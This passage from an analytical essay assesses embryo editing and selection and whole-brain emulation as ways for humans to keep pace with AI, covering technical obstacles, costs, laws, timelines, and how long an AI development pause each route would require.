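Present methods are far from able to do this. Base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and CRISPR Medicine News' *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* describes a study in which it did much less damage to human embryos than ordinary CRISPR. But many embryos ended up as mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells, and the number of unintended edits varied a great deal. The researchers don't consider the method ready for use in patients. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight thinks that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Herasight sells embryo selection, so he has a commercial reason to favor it over editing, but rival companies working on editing haven't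 shown that he's wrong.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains, and his *Methods for strong human germline engineering* surveys the editing and selection methods that seem feasible within about two decades. Most of them face one obstacle, which he calls *epigenomic correctness*. DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and an embryo needs both sets to develop normally. Choosing among ordinary IVF embryos leaves the marks largely alone, while growing cells for months in a dish can disturb them. Editing cells in a dish would otherwise be attractive, because a laboratory could read the DNA afterwards and discard every cell with a mistake.

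The law is another barrier. Live Science (2026) reports that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection of embryos, though with loopholes. Many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 blocked the drug regulator from considering applications to start such pregnancies. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Governments could change these laws within a year or two, but it would still take decades to find out whether edited children stay healthy.

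### Copying a brain into a computer

A person whose genes had been selected or edited would still think with neurons. Of these routes, only brain emulation could in principle give a human mind the speed of a machine. Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco company working on it, promises an upload that "can run faster than real time and keep up with AI".

An emulation has to work the way the brain does inside, and not merely behave like it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model that someone trains on a person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. Making one takes four kinds of work:

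1. Recording living neurons, to learn how they respond to their inputs.
2. Scanning a dead brain, by preserving it chemically, slicing it thinly and imaging every slice.
3. Tracing each neuron through the images to find what it connects to.
4. Simulating the resulting network, with a body and surroundings for it to control.

Tracing has improved the most. The first complete map of a nervous system, that of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced the largest map so far, of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map took a decade, and they write that modeling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

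Mammal brains are much harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more branches. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, estimates that correcting the computer's tracing errors costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that price, a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Google's latest tracing program reduces human correction about 80-fold, which would cut the cost to roughly $1 trillion. Schons expects further automation to lower the cost of a first human map to about $100 billion.

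Experts disagree about how long it will take to map the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Schons sees a path to a complete map in about five years for $100 million. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives researchers' estimates of another 10 to 15 years.

However, scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't emulate its 302 neurons. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the institute, concludes that wiring alone doesn't contain the necessary information. The diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, or how hormones and other chemicals change a neuron's behavior. Researchers could learn this by recording every neuron, but the best recordings capture only about half of them, in worms that can't move.

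Optical methods can record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion, about 860,000 times as many. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that data gathering has improved roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 85 years. Researchers therefore hope to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, an approach Schons calls speculative but promising.

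### The fly that Eon uploaded

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a simulated brain controlling a virtual fruit fly as it walked and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model had over 125,000 neurons and that Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years.

Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues replied with a "digital sphinx", a fly's body that walked under the control of a worm's brain. They had connected the two with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system until it earns a high score. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. Eon had used the same kind of training to connect its own fly's brain and body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so its video can't show how much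 the fly's brain contributed. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, acknowledged that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A Berkeley group made a smaller claim with better evidence for an earlier model, published in 2024. The group used the wiring of a fly's 140,000 neurons to predict which would respond when the fly tasted sugar, and the predictions matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model didn't reproduce learning, flight or courtship, and most of its neurons never fired.

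Researchers have built larger simulations but filled in the missing data with guesses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of a mouse's cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The model ran on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it isn't a copy of any actual mouse's cortex.

### Whether an emulation would be fast

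So far, the largest simulated brains run slower than real ones. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips (GPUs), with wiring guessed from a coarse scan of one researcher's brain. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. To reach fifty times human speed, it would have to run 6,000 times as fast.

Adding chips wouldn't be enough, because the chips spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another. If the simulation has to exchange messages once per millisecond of brain time, and each exchange takes a hundredth of a millisecond, the emulation can never run more than 100 times as fast as a brain, however fast each chip computes. Eon's remark that transistors are a billion times as fast as neurons leaves out this delay.

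Cost would keep the number of emulations small. The forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which its author drafted with an AI's help, estimates that one emulation running at ordinary human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. At 20,000 chips each, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, whereas Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of an engineer's work for $1 to $10.

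The first emulations might not be much use for research either. The memo points out that most current models keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn or form lasting memories. An emulation like that couldn't continue a line of reasoning from one day to the next. To fix this, scientists would have to work out how connections change over hours and days, but the methods for imaging individual connections destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same connection twice.

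The scan is a further obstacle for anyone who hopes to keep pace personally. It needs a resolution of about 15 nanometers. A brain scanner that works on living people resolves about 100 micrometers, which is nearly 7,000 times too coarse in every direction, so the person would have to die first. Scanning also could not settle whether the copy would be that person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them generic minds rather than copies of particular people.

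Schons suggests that a convincing emulation of an animal with under a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years, one of a mouse in the 2030s and one of a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these dates optimistic and allows another 20 to 50 years for the human one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money could presumably bring the date forward. Schons doubts AI would shorten the timeline as much as readers might expect, because chemistry and tissue handling limit the speed of many steps.

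### How long a pause each route would need

Forecasts for AI are much earlier, though they also vary more. In April 2026, AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, gave two median forecasts for an "automated coder", mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. The median expert in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. An automated coder might come years before AGI, but it could speed up AI research, so it is a natural point to stop if people wanted to augment themselves first, as Yudkowsky proposes.

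The table shows how many years AI development would have to wait for each route. It counts genetic routes from the year the first children reach 25. For the larger genetic gains, it uses 2045 as the end of Benson-Tilsen's two decades, and for emulation it uses 2048.

| Route | Could matter from | Wait from mid-2028 | Wait from mid-2030 | Wait from 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Now | None | None | None |
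| Embryo selection in 2027 | 2052 | 24 years | 22 years | 2 years |
| Large genetic gains | 2070 | 42 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| Human emulation, Schons's date | 2048 | 20 years | 18 years | None |
| Same, with his 20 to 50 extra years | 2068–2098 | 40–70 years | 38–68 years | 18–48 years |

In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for an "extra year or two" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Counting from either of the AI Futures dates, that delay is at most about a ninth of the shortest wait for anything stronger than a drug. It would be long enough for embryo selection only if the Forecasting Research Institute's median is right. Even then, only the few 25-year-olds whose parents had selected them in 2027 would benefit, and they would gain perhaps 5 to 7 points each.

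Faster research could shorten some of these waits, but halting AI would also remove the best way to speed up research. The genetic routes include 25 years for a child to grow up, which research cannot shorten and which Amdahl's law would therefore treat as a fixed part of the work. Even if scientists perfected large genetic gains tomorrow, the first people to benefit would turn 25 in the early 2050s.

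Emulation doesn't require waiting for a child to grow up, and a short pause might be long enough if it came after AGI instead of before. The forum memo estimates that an AGI could produce a human emulation in about six months if everything went right the first time, though over a year is more realistic. Deutsch suggested the opposite order when he wrote that digital immortality might come before AGI. People would have to trust the AGI to do the work, and to wait while it did. Even then, the first emulation would start at roughly the speed of an ordinary person.
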